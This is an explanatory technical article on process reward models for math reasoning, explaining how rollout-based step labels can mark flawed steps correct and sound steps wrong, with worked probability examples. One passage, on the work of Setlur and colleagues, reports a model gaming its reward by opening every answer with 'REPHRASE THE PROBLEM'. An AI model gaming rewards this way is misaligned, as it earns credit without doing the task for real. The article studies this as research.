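# Why rollout-based step labels mislabel flawed and sound reasoning steps

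## How sampled completions become step labels

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a worked solution to a problem. The solutions usually come from a large language model, which writes out its reasoning step by step before it states an answer. The problems are mostly mathematical, because a program can check the final answer. Developers use the scores to pick the best of many sampled solutions to one problem, or as rewards when they train the language model with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

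An outcome reward model is the simpler alternative. It learns from final answers alone, so labeling a sampled solution only requires comparing its answer with the known one. But most sampled solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, as Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and the label "wrong" doesn't show where. A solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning is also labeled right. Step labels show where the mistake is, and they reward reasoning that people have endorsed, which Lightman and colleagues consider a safety advantage.

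Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI got better results with step labels than with outcome labels. When choosing among 1,860 sampled solutions per problem, the PRM selected a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out competition problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome model. The two models had been trained on different datasets, so the team repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers, and step labels again gave better results.

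People had to write the original step labels. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 of them on about 100,000 solutions. Few research groups can pay for that, especially on problems that need a trained mathematician, so there is interest in automatic labels. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), human annotators and the outcomes of sampled continuations remain the two main sources of step labels.

### Labelling a solution with completions

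The standard automatic method comes from *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). It defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer" and estimates that potential by having a language model try to reach the answer from that step.

The procedure needs a problem, its reference answer and a model-written solution. A program first splits the solution into steps, usually at line breaks, which is a crude rule. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, observe that many steps in Math-Shepherd's data are not coherent units of meaning, so a label may cover only part of a thought.

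The program next passes the problem and the first step, together called a prefix, to a language model called the completer. The completer continues the solution to a final answer K times, with some randomness so that the continuations differ. Each continuation is called a completion, or rollout. The program then repeats this with the problem and the first two steps as the prefix, then the first three, and so on to the end. Wang and colleagues set K to 8 and used LLemma-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, as the completer. A ten-step solution therefore takes eighty completions, and they labelled roughly 440,000 solutions. The 2023 preprint of *Math-Shepherd* says that this takes a lot of computing but costs far less than human annotation.

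Last, the program compares the final answer of each completion with the reference answer. Nothing in this comparison involves reading the step. If m of the K completions from a prefix match the reference, the last step of that prefix gets one of two labels:

- soft label = m / K
- hard label = 1 (correct) if m ≥ 1, and 0 (wrong) if m = 0

Suppose a model is asked how many bags a bakery fills if it makes 6 trays of 15 rolls, sells 48 and packs the rest in bags of 7. The correct answer is 6, since 90 − 48 = 42 and 42 ÷ 7 = 6. The model writes the solution below, which contains a subtraction error, and the completer produces eight completions from each prefix.

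| Step | Text of the step | Sound? | Completions that answer 6 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 15 = 90, so there are 90 rolls. | yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2 | 90 − 48 = 52, so 52 rolls remain. | no | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 3 | 52 ÷ 7 is a little over 7, so the answer is 7 bags. | no | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

After step 1, seven of the eight completions reach the correct answer. After step 2, seven continue with 52 rolls, but one redoes the subtraction, gets 42 and answers 6. The hard label marks step 2 as correct because one success is enough, but the soft label falls from 0.875 to 0.125.

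Researchers have varied the rule. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), which applies the idea to software testing, a first step passes only if at least half of its completions succeed. The same holds for a step whose preceding prefix had no successes. Other steps must meet a threshold on relative progress, so a drop as steep as the one at step 2 could count against the step. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) still use the plain rule in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, where they build their starting dataset from hard labels with K = 8.

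Once every step has a label, training the PRM is ordinary supervised learning. The model outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each step, and training penalises the distance between score and label. Wang and colleagues used hard labels for convenience, with one output token standing for "has potential" and another for "no potential". The training data includes the problem, the steps and the labels but not the completions, so the PRM also learns to predict any mistakes in the labels.

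OmegaPRM, a method from Luo and colleagues, reduces the number of completions by using binary search to look for the first failing step. It samples completions from the middle of the solution, moves to the later half if any succeeds and to the earlier half if none does, and repeats until one step remains. Each round applies the same test as a hard label, so the labels still mean the same thing.

Labeling steps from sampled completions works only when there is a reference answer to compare the completions with. Luo and colleagues name this as a limitation, since open-ended tasks have no such answer.

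### False positives, false negatives and the first wrong step

Step 2 of the bakery solution is a false positive, a flawed step that the procedure labels correct. A false negative is a sound step that the procedure labels incorrect. Step 1 correctly computes 6 × 15 = 90, but it would have been a false negative if all eight completions had made mistakes after it. Xie and colleagues use the terms this way, but some other papers treat "error" as the positive class, which swaps the names.

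The papers that introduced the method list label noise among their limitations. Luo and colleagues mention false positives and false negatives, while the Math-Shepherd preprint describes the noise in more general terms and compares a small sample of its labels with human ones.

In many datasets a solution ends at the first step labelled wrong. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) delete every later step from their training data, reasoning that its validity no longer matters after an error and that keeping it might confuse the model. Lightman and colleagues had their human labellers stop at the same point, partly to save work, because without an easy final answer to check, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. In *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators instead look for the first significant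 error, and all the steps after it count as incorrect.

Cutting the solution short makes the position of the first "wrong" label especially important. If the label comes too late, as in the bakery example, the flawed step enters the training data as an example of good reasoning. If it comes too early, on a sound step, the PRM learns to reject that step, and any sound steps after it are left out of the data.

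### PRM800K and ProcessBench

Identifying a mistaken rollout label requires comparing it with a better judgement of the step. Most of the literature uses two collections of human labels for this.

PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released, contains about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions to some 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. A single model derived from GPT-4 generated the solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. Under the instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Everything else is negative, so a step can be labelled negative for being unreasonable even if it contains no false statement. Labellers saw the final answer because it sometimes helped them clear up misunderstandings, but they weren't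 shown a reference solution because it might have biased them towards one route.

OpenAI checked PRM800K's labellers against the researchers' own labels. Before the main phase, each candidate labelled 30 test questions, and OpenAI admitted only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. It also added test questions at random during the work and removed labellers whose quality slipped too far. Since 75% is not an especially high threshold, the labels are better treated as careful human opinion than as ground truth.

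The selection of solutions is skewed as well. In the phase that produced about 95% of the labels, the researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that their best PRM had rated highly but that had wrong final answers. Only 13.2% of the solutions from that phase reach the correct answer. This selection made each label more informative for training, but it left PRM800K far from a random sample of model reasoning. The Math-Shepherd preprint adds that text from a GPT-4 model differs from the output of the open models that other groups train and test.

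*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test set built at Alibaba from 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. It has 400 solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the last two at olympiad level. Half of the solutions from each source have a correct final answer. Because the models broke their text into lines quite differently, the team had a language model redraw the step boundaries so that each step formed a complete piece of reasoning.

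The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an examination. Their only task was to locate the earliest error or declare the whole solution correct. Errors included wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications. Even they hesitated when they did not know how to solve a problem themselves, so the team gave them the reference solutions, which PRM800K's labellers never had.

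Three annotators examined each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined until three gave the same answer. The team discarded about 30% of all solutions because five annotators could not produce such a majority. It also dropped the under 1% of cases in which the annotators found no error but the final answer was wrong. Among the remaining solutions, the first three annotators all agreed on 95.9% of the error-free ones from GSM8K, but on only 47.8% of the flawed ones from Omni-MATH. The labels are therefore least certain in the hardest part of ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong and that the discarded solutions may have involved the most difficult problems.

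ProcessBench, like most of PRM800K, labels steps only up to the first error, because it can be unclear whether a later step should count as correct. One ProcessBench problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses a false identity, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), to get cos(−28°). The next step uses the fact that cosine is an even function to get cos(−28°) = cos 28°, which is true but leads to the wrong answer, 28. One annotator could call this step correct because it follows from the line above, and another could call it incorrect because it belongs to an argument that has already gone wrong. Both readings are reasonable, and they agree up to the first error.

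### Best-of-N and ProcessBench F1

Researchers judge trained PRMs mainly by two tests. One is best-of-N, in which a language model writes N solutions to each problem and the PRM picks the one it scores highest. The result is the share of problems where the chosen solution has the right final answer. A PRM scores each step, so the tester must combine the step scores into one score for the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, and Wang and colleagues take the lowest. Zhang and colleagues set N to 8, and Wang and colleagues set it to 256. The usual baseline is majority voting, which picks the most common answer among the N solutions and needs no reward model. Best-of-N checks only the final answer, so a PRM gets full credit for choosing a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step.

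ProcessBench F1 looks at the steps. The tester reads off the first step that the PRM rejects, for instance the first with a score below 0.5, which is the cut-off in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), and compares it with the human label. This yields two accuracies. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds the first error at exactly the right step, and b the share of error-free solutions in which it rejects nothing. F1 is their harmonic mean:

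F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A PRM that marks every step correct has a = 0 and b = 100%, so its F1 is 0. With a = 20% and b = 90%, F1 is about 33%, while a plain average would be 55%. Researchers compute F1 separately for each of the four groups of problems and often report the average. A near miss gets no partial credit, so on the bakery solution, accepting step 2 and rejecting step 3 would count as a failure, just like finding no error.

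## What a rollout label estimates, and how that differs from validity

The completions behind a rollout label are a small sample of everything the completer might have written from that prefix. Some of the possible continuations end in the reference answer and others don't. The probability that a randomly drawn one does is the success probability of the prefix. For a prefix p and a completer C, write it as

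V(p, C) = Pr(a completion of p written by C ends in the reference answer)

In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the value function. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) defines it equivalently as the average score over all possible completions, weighted by how likely the completer is to write each one. A completion scores 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. A soft label is the average score of only K sampled completions.

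A soft label has expected value V(p, C) and standard error √(V(1 − V) / K). With K = 8 and V = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.18, so a prefix from which the completer succeeds half the time will often get a label of 0.375 or 0.625. A hard label estimates the probability that at least one of K completions succeeds, which rises with K.

More sampling makes a soft label a better estimate of V(p, C), but V(p, C) counts matching answers regardless of how the completer reached them. Zhang and colleagues argue that simply raising K reduces the variance but takes considerable compute and still includes completions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

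Validity depends on p alone. A step is valid if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps, whichever model completes the solution. Xie and colleagues argue that correctness is an intrinsic property of the reasoning, so a step's label should not change with the model that continues it. Rollout labels do change with the completer. In the bakery example, seven of eight completions succeeded after "6 × 15 = 90". A weaker completer that regularly fails at subtraction might succeed in only one of eight from the same line. Both labels could be accurate estimates, because the two completers have different success probabilities, and sampling a thousand completions from each would not remove the difference.

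Human labels don't measure only validity either, since PRM800K's labellers could also reject a step as unreasonable. But that judgement doesn't depend on whether a particular model can finish the solution.

### Four combinations of validity and success

A step can be valid but have a low success probability, or be invalid but have a high one. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, which is 5,050, and the completer is a small model that handles short calculations well, makes mistakes in long ones and only sometimes checks earlier lines. The table shows four possible first steps, with invented but plausible success probabilities.

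| Case | First step | What the completer tends to do next | V(p, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and promising | 1 + 100 = 101, 2 + 99 = 101 and so on, which gives 50 pairs. | Multiplies 50 by 101 | 0.9 |
| Valid but unhelpful | Add from the left: 1 + 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6. | Works through 97 more additions and slips somewhere | 0.1 |
| Invalid but recoverable | There are 50 pairs of 101, so the sum is 50 × 101 = 5,500. | Sometimes redoes the product before answering | 0.4 |
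| Invalid and fatal | The average of the numbers is 50, so the sum is 100 × 50. | Answers 5,000 | 0 |

No threshold on the success probability separates the sound steps from the flawed ones here. The false product has a higher soft label than the left-to-right addition, so any threshold that accepts the addition also accepts the false product. This would remain true with unlimited sampling.

A stronger completer would change most of these numbers without changing the validity of the four steps. For example, it might abandon the long addition after two terms and use the pairs instead, or notice that the average is 50.5.

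Valid but unhelpful steps occur in real data. *GLoRe* (Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) studies how language models repair wrong solutions to school-level word problems. In one example, a model struggles to divide by a fraction. All the steps before the division are valid, but a repair that keeps them forces the model either to attempt the division again or to choose the wrong operation. A repair that starts from scratch can avoid the division. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on GSM8K, each kind of repair fixed about 28% of the wrong solutions, and 41% were fixed by at least one kind. Valid but unhelpful steps are probably one reason restarting helps on problems where continuing fails. Another may be that the repair model sometimes kept a flawed step, because it relied on a trained reward model's estimate of where the first error was.

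### The two limiting completers

The labels depend on the completer, but even a perfect completer would not make them all correct. A completer that solves every problem and is free to start afresh would reach the right answer from any prefix. Given "The average of the numbers is 50", it would write that the average is really 50.5 and answer 5,050. Given nonsense, it would ignore it and solve the problem. V(p, C) would be 1 for every prefix, so every step would pass, including the flawed ones.

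At the other extreme, if the completer never succeeds, V(p, C) is 0 for every prefix. Every step then gets a failing label, even the steps of an error-free solution that is one line from the end.

In each limit, every step gets the same label, so the labels contain no information about which steps are sound. They may still look accurate. If 80% of steps are sound, the perfect completer's labels agree with validity 80% of the time because they mark every step as sound. Between the limits, a stronger completer fails less often after sound steps but recovers more often after flawed ones, which removes some false negatives and adds some false positives. Which effect is larger depends on the problems and the models, so it has to be measured.

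Setlur and colleagues built a toy task that shows the problem with completers that are too weak or too strong. A small model must write a string of ten numbers that contains a hidden sequence of five. Whenever the latest numbers match the start of the hidden sequence, a separate, artificial completer favours the correct next number by an adjustable factor. They used the change in this completer's success probability after each number as an extra training reward. The reward helped only when the factor was between 8 and 15. Below that range, the completer failed even from partly correct strings, and above it, the completer succeeded almost equally often from all of them, so in both cases the change was close to zero after nearly every number. With a factor of 10, the trained model reached 100% accuracy in 350 rounds, while training on the final outcome alone was ineffective.

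### Reward models and value models

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. A process reward model (PRM) evaluates whether the current step is correct, and its output should be deterministic. A value model predicts how likely the solution is to reach the correct answer. In their account, developers who train a PRM on rollout labels are in effect training a value model, then using it to judge whether steps are correct.

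Researchers use "process reward model" (PRM) both for models that estimate how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer and for models that judge whether the step itself is correct, which hides the difference. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note both uses in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* and say they mean step correctness. Two papers can therefore both report better PRMs that were trained for different targets.

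The difference matters particularly for soft labels. Step 1 of the bakery solution has a soft label of 0.875, which is a reasonable forecast, but a judge should score it 1 because it is entirely correct. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on many fully correct steps labeled below 1 makes a model less able to tell good steps from bad ones. A hard label would be 1 for this step, but it is also 1 for step 2, which is flawed.

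A teacher checking a proof needs to know whether each step is valid, but a program searching for a correct answer may benefit more from an estimate of how likely it is to reach one from each step. In Zhang and colleagues' best-of-8 comparison, a PRM trained on their rollout labels did slightly better than one trained on human labels.

Havrilla and colleagues compared error-based and forecast-based feedback for repairing solutions. The error-based feedback marked the first step that looked wrong. The forecast-based feedback marked the point after which the model's own chance of success started to fall, whether or not the next step contained an error. The model repaired 21% of the wrong solutions with error-based feedback and 14% with forecast-based feedback, although the forecasts should have suited it better because they take account of what it finds difficult. Havrilla and colleagues attribute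 the lower rate to noisy value estimates, so the result is only weak evidence against forecasts in general.

### Labels as an approximation to an optimal solver

The best case for treating rollout labels as judgements of validity comes from *GLoRe*. Havrilla and colleagues replace the actual completer in V(p, C) with an optimal solver, which can finish the problem from any logically valid prefix, and call the resulting value V*. V* is 1 for a prefix without mistakes and 0 for a prefix with a mistake that will lead to a wrong answer. It no longer depends on the choice of completer, and it largely coincides with validity.

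Nobody has an optimal solver, so Havrilla and colleagues approximate one with hard labels. They sample eight completions per step from an ordinary model and label the step positive if at least one reaches the correct answer. One success is enough because adding steps to a text involves no chance outside the solver's control, so an optimal solver could take any route the ordinary model found. Eight failures are much weaker evidence, since the model may have missed a route that exists. The labels therefore tend to underestimate V*, and better completers or more samples should bring them closer to it.

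This gives the hard label a rationale that the soft label lacks. The soft label is an average, so it penalises a step for the completer's weaknesses, while the hard label is a maximum and indicates only whether the problem is still solvable. Havrilla and colleagues found the same penalty in reward models trained on single outcomes, which learn something close to the ordinary model's success probability. If that model almost always fails at division, the reward model predicts failure on a division problem before the solution has begun. It then reports nonexistent errors when it is used to locate mistakes.

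Their reward model trained on "any of eight" labels classified 81% of intermediate steps correctly on GSM8K with the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 73% for the outcome-trained one. The outcome-trained model did better on final answers, at 85% compared with 80%. This pattern would be expected if the first reward model had learned whether a problem was still solvable, and the second whether the particular model generating the solution would solve it. However, the step labels in the test came from the same rollout procedure as the training labels, so the eight-point gain doesn't directly measure agreement with validity.

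The argument has a weak point in its definition of V*. A prefix with a mistake has V* = 0 only if the mistake "will result in an incorrect final answer". An optimal solver that may correct earlier lines can always recover from the mistake, so V* is 1 for every prefix, the first limiting case above. V* matches validity only if the solver must build on the prefix without correcting it.

Havrilla and colleagues tried to enforce this. They accept a successful completion only if it uses the intermediate results of the steps it is supposed to verify, which they check by searching the later text for those results as strings. In the bakery example, the completion that recovers from "90 − 48 = 52" continues with 42 and never uses 52, so the check discards it. Step 2 then has no successful completions, and its hard label correctly becomes 0.

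The check is crude, though. A completion that says "52 is wrong, it should be 42" contains the string 52 and could pass. A completion that takes a different but sound route may not need an earlier result, and discarding that completion can lead to a valid step being labeled as flawed.

A further rule also marks every step before a positive step as positive. This makes sense for solvability, because someone who can finish from step 5 could have reached step 5 from step 3. It is less safe for validity, because if a solution makes an error at step 3 and corrects it at step 5, the rule can label step 3 positive when a rollout succeeds after the correction.

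Havrilla and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of error remain. They labelled 257 steps of GSM8K solutions by hand and found that 94% of the rollout labels agreed with theirs. That is good agreement, but the problems were easy and the completer dates from early 2024. Under the optimal-solver reading, a rollout label does approximate validity, provided the completer can reach the right answer from nearly every sound prefix and something stops it from repairing flawed ones. A stronger completer can finish from more of the sound prefixes, but it is also harder to stop from repairing the flawed ones.

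### Progress under a separate prover

Setlur and colleagues argue that a step reward should help a model find correct final answers, and that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to get there. They therefore reject the common view that process rewards should mainly measure mathematical correctness, and they don't try to recover validity.

They do criticise plain success probability as a reward, but for a different reason: it mixes the merit of a step with the merit of everything before it. Their example uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, samples several next steps for each and retains the highest-scoring results. In the example, a new step lowers one partial solution's good chance of success by 0.05, while a different step raises another's poor chance by 0.20. Ranking the results by success probability can keep the harmful step and drop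 the helpful one, because the first solution started with a much higher chance of success.

Their remedy is to reward the change:

progress = V(prefix with the step, C) − V(prefix without the step, C)

In reinforcement learning this difference is called the advantage. If we use the soft labels of the bakery solution as estimates, the progress is 0.125 − 0.875 = −0.75 at step 2 and 0 − 0.125 = −0.125 at step 3, so the largest drop is at step 2, where the real error is. Estimated differences are noisier than single labels. If both success probabilities are near 0.5 and K is 8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.25.

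The completer in this formula, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover, should be a different model from the base model, which is the one being improved. Training the base model on final outcomes already uses its own advantages implicitly, so adding them as step rewards produces the same update as using outcomes alone.

A very weak prover fails before and after almost every step, and a very strong one succeeds before and after, so progress is near zero either way. A prover of intermediate strength is more informative, as the best-of-K family shows. A best-of-K prover makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability v, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − v)^K.

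If a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 from one candidate step and 0.1 from another, the gap between the steps is 0.20. It grows to 0.42 for best-of-4 and shrinks to 0.03 for best-of-32, where both probabilities are close to 1. These numbers are only illustrative, but the experiments follow the same pattern. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model as the base, best-of-4 provers led to better search results than best-of-2 or best-of-32 at every beam size. When Setlur and colleagues used whole models as provers, a nine-billion-parameter model helped a 27-billion-parameter base model more than the base model did as its own prover.

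A prover can distinguish between steps and still mislead the base model. For example, a prover that excels at algebra might give a high value to an algebraic set-up that the base model can't finish. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the base model's improvement, under idealised conditions with exact success probabilities. The bound has two parts. One is the variance of the prover's progress values across the steps the base model would propose. The other measures how well those values agree with the base model's own, and strong disagreement can cancel the benefit.

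When the prover's plain success probability replaced progress as the reward, the base model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Restating a problem is valid and harmless, so a capable prover still often succeeds afterwards, and the step received a high reward. Asked how many different four-person committees a club of 25 can choose, the trained model restated the question, wrote down the right formula and answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. Rewarding progress gives the restatement about zero, because the prover was just as likely to succeed without it.

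The method guided search well in these experiments. Beam search with progress rewards was more than 8% more accurate than picking among complete solutions with an outcome reward model, and reinforcement learning gained more than 6%. Both figures are for final-answer accuracy.

Progress, the change in the completer's success probability, does not measure validity either. In the example of summing 1 to 100, assume this probability is 0.7 before the first step. The left-to-right addition then has a progress of −0.6, and the false product 50 × 101 = 5,500 has a progress of −0.3. Penalizing the sound step more is sensible for guiding this completer, which is more likely to fail after choosing the long addition. But it would be a mistake to train a model on these numbers and then use it to mark a student's work.

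### Separate outputs for correctness and success

A developer can train a model to provide both kinds of information, as Chen, He and colleagues (2025) do with BiRM in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*. They take the idea from A*, a classic shortest-path algorithm that ranks each point by the distance travelled to reach it plus the estimated distance left to the goal.

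BiRM is one language model with two small output layers. One layer scores the correctness of each step, and its training labels come from DeepSeek-V3, a large language model that reads the steps and judges them. The other layer predicts future success and can learn from ordinary rollout labels with eight completions per step. When ranking solutions, Chen and colleagues combine the two:

f = g + βh

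Here g summarises the correctness scores of the steps so far (for instance, as their product), h is the predicted probability of success, and β sets the weight of h.

Before testing the combination, they compared a correctness model and a value model on PRMBench, a test of how well such models detect faulty steps. The correctness model was better at detecting errors early in a solution, and the value model was better at detecting later ones. This may be because a completer has many chances to recover from an early error or to fail after a sound early step. It has fewer chances to do either near the end, so success and validity are more closely linked there. BiRM did better than both models throughout.

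The two kinds of information also seem complementary when choosing among solutions. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and between 128 and 512 samples per problem, a PRM for correctness and a model trained on Math-Shepherd-style rollout labels each averaged 66.3% across three test sets, while BiRM averaged 68.3%. This modest gain is again in correct final answers.

To judge whether a step is valid, Chen and colleagues get correctness labels from an LLM that reads the step, and they use the rollout label only for what it estimates. The LLM judge can be wrong too, but its mistakes don't come from what a completer does later.

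The combined score f is still a score for search. With β = 1, a step that is probably flawed but easy to recover from (g = 0.2, h = 0.9) scores 1.1, higher than the 1.05 for a step that is almost certainly sound but unpromising (g = 0.95, h = 0.1). Anyone who needs to know whether a step is sound would have to look at g separately.

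## The probability that a flawed step passes or a sound step fails

Two numbers determine how often a hard label is wrong: the completer's success probability after the step, and the number of completions. For short, let v stand for that probability, V(p, C). If the K completions are independent draws, all of them miss with probability (1 − v)^K, so

P(step passes) = 1 − (1 − v)^K

P(step fails) = (1 − v)^K

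A pass is a false positive if the step is flawed, and a failure is a false negative if the step is sound.

If the completer reaches the right answer from a step one time in ten (v = 0.1), all K = 8 rollouts fail with probability 0.9^8, or 0.43. A flawed step with this v therefore passes 57% of the time, and a sound one fails 43% of the time. The formula doesn't include validity, so a flawed step and a sound step with the same v are equally likely to be labeled "correct". Their two error rates always add up to 100%, as they would if the labels were random.

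Eight misses are also weak evidence that v is close to zero. *REIN* (2026), a paper on training language models to abstain from answers they are likely to get wrong, gives a bound for whole problems that also applies to prefixes. If all K rollouts miss, v is at most 1 − α^(1/K) with confidence 1 − α. At 95% confidence, the bound is 0.31 for K = 8 and 0.17 for K = 16. A completer that succeeds from a sound step three times in ten could therefore still miss all eight times by chance.

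*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a problem can be solvable within 256 attempts and still show no success in eight. If a problem has a 90% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, the pass formula gives a v of about 0.009 and a 93% chance that all eight attempts fail.

### More completions and stricter thresholds

Raising K reduces false negatives and increases false positives. The table shows both rates for steps with v = 0.05 under the usual rule that a step passes if at least one rollout succeeds.

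| Completions (K) | Sound step fails | Flawed step passes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 34% |
| 16 | 44% | 56% |
| 32 | 19% | 81% |
| 64 | 4% | 96% |

With enough completions, every step with v above zero passes, including any error that the completer occasionally corrects.

A stricter threshold makes flawed steps less likely to pass and sound steps more likely to fail. *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models* (2024), for example, counts a step as correct only if the number of successes exceeds a chosen threshold. The next table assumes the completer succeeds more often from the sound step (v = 0.3) than from the flawed one (v = 0.1).

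| Successes required | Flawed step passes | Sound step fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 57% | 6% |
| 2 of 8 | 19% | 26% |
| 3 of 8 | 4% | 55% |
| 1 of 64 | 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 13 of 64 | 1% | 3% |

With eight completions, a stricter threshold passes fewer flawed steps but fails more sound ones. With 64, a threshold of 13 successes makes both errors rare, because the share of successes settles near v as K grows and 13/64 lies between 0.1 and 0.3. More sampling can therefore help a lot if the developer raises the threshold as K increases.

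This works only if v is higher after sound steps than after flawed ones, and the developer can guess by how much. In the earlier example of summing 1 to 100, the success probability was 0.4 after the false product and 0.1 after the valid left-to-right addition, so this threshold with 64 completions would mislabel both steps almost every time. It would also fail nearly all sound steps on a hard problem where v = 0.05.

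Sampling 64 completions takes eight times as much computing as sampling eight, and that computing could go into labelling more solutions. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes this trade-off and suggests that a greater variety of solutions makes a PRM more tolerant of slightly less accurate labels. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) starts with six completions per prefix and adds more, up to 32, where the success rate is still uncertain, which reduces the computing needed to estimate v.

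A soft label needs no threshold, but at v = 0.5 and K = 8 it has a standard error of 0.18. The label equals 0.5 only 27% of the time, and 29% of the time it is at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. Halving the standard error takes 32 completions. In the last table, the sound step has v = 0.3 and the flawed step has v = 0.1. With eight completions each, the sound step gets the higher soft label 76% of the time, the two tie 15% of the time, and the flawed step gets the higher label 8% of the time.

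Sampling noise is only part of the error when a PRM later scores another model's work. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, write the error as a sum:

score − v₂ = (score − v₁) + (v₁ − v₂)

Here v₁ is the success probability of the completer that produced the labels, and v₂ is that of the model whose work the PRM scores. More completions can reduce the difference between the score and v₁, but they don't change v₁ − v₂. When Qiao and colleagues measured v₂ with a weak two-billion-parameter model, the PRM's scores were too high on average.

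### Easy and hard problems

The rates so far start from a step whose validity is known. Someone who uses a finished dataset has only the labels, and needs to know what share of the "correct" ones belong to flawed steps and what share of the "wrong" ones belong to sound steps. Those shares also depend on how many steps are sound to begin with. If s is the share of sound steps,

false share of "correct" labels = (1 − s) × P(flawed step passes) / [s × P(sound step passes) + (1 − s) × P(flawed step passes)]

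The false share of "wrong" labels is the same expression with sound and flawed exchanged and "fails" in place of "passes".

In this example, two sets of 1,000 steps, one from easy problems and one from hard problems, each contain 800 sound steps and 200 flawed ones. Each step gets eight completions. On the easy problems, v is 0.6 after a sound step and 0.1 after a flawed one. On the hard problems, it is 0.05 and 0.005.

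| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps that pass | 799 | 269 |
| Flawed steps that pass | 114 | 8 |
| Sound steps that fail | 1 | 531 |
| Flawed steps that fail | 86 | 192 |
| False share of "correct" labels | 12% | 3% |
| False share of "wrong" labels | 1% | 73% |

On the easy problems, a "wrong" label is almost always accurate, but more than half of the flawed steps pass. Nearly three in four "wrong" labels on the hard problems belong to sound steps, though the "correct" labels there are reliable. Overall, the rollout labels are right 89% of the time on the easy problems and 46% on the hard ones. Marking every step correct without any sampling would be right 80% of the time in both sets.

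With 64 completions and the same one-success rule, the share of "wrong" labels that are false would drop from 73% to 17% on the hard set, while the share of "correct" labels that are false would rise only to 7%. But on the easy set, practically all the flawed steps would pass, so the labels would carry almost no information. A single K for a dataset of mixed difficulty is therefore a compromise, and a developer who checks label quality only on easy problems could choose a poor K for harder ones.

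The success probabilities and the 80% share in this example are assumptions, and actual error rates have to come from comparisons with human labels. Assuming independent draws is safer, since the completer normally samples each completion separately from the same prefix. Assuming the same v for every sound step is less realistic. If half the sound steps had v = 0.59 and half had v = 0.01, the average would still be 0.3, but 46% of them would fail, compared with 6% if all of them had v = 0.3. A few sound steps from which the completer hardly ever reaches the right answer can therefore cause most of the false negatives.

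### Errors that accumulate over a solution

Even a low error rate per step becomes a problem in a long solution, especially where the first "wrong" label ends the training example. With v = 0.3 and K = 8, a sound step fails 5.8% of the time. For ten sound steps in a row,

P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − 0.058)^10 ≈ 0.45

Suppose an eleventh step is flawed and has v = 0.1. It gets the first "wrong" label only if all ten sound steps pass (55% probability) and the flawed step fails (43%). The probability of both is 24%.

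Requiring two successes in eight rollouts works much worse over this whole solution than for a single step, where it looked like a reasonable balance. All ten sound steps pass only 5% of the time, so the label lands in the right place only 4% of the time. If one success in 64 is required, the label is right 0.1% of the time, because the flawed step nearly always passes. If 13 in 64 are required, it is right 73% of the time.

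The calculation uses the same v for all ten sound steps. In practice, a completer that can't do the last part of a problem will tend to fail from every earlier step as well, so false alarms would be concentrated in certain solutions. Suppose v is 0.55 at every step in half of the solutions and 0.05 at every step in the other half. False alarms would then occur in 51% of solutions, close to the 45% above, but they would affect only 2% of the first half and practically all of the second. Training data cut at the first "wrong" label would then lose most of its sound reasoning on hard problems.

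OmegaPRM finds the first failing step by binary search, which tests fewer prefixes than checking every step and so has fewer chances of a false alarm. In a sixteen-step solution whose only error is in the last step, with v = 0.3 after each of the others, testing all fifteen sound steps produces at least one false alarm 59% of the time. Binary search tests only four of them (steps 8, 12, 14 and 15), which lowers the risk to 21%.

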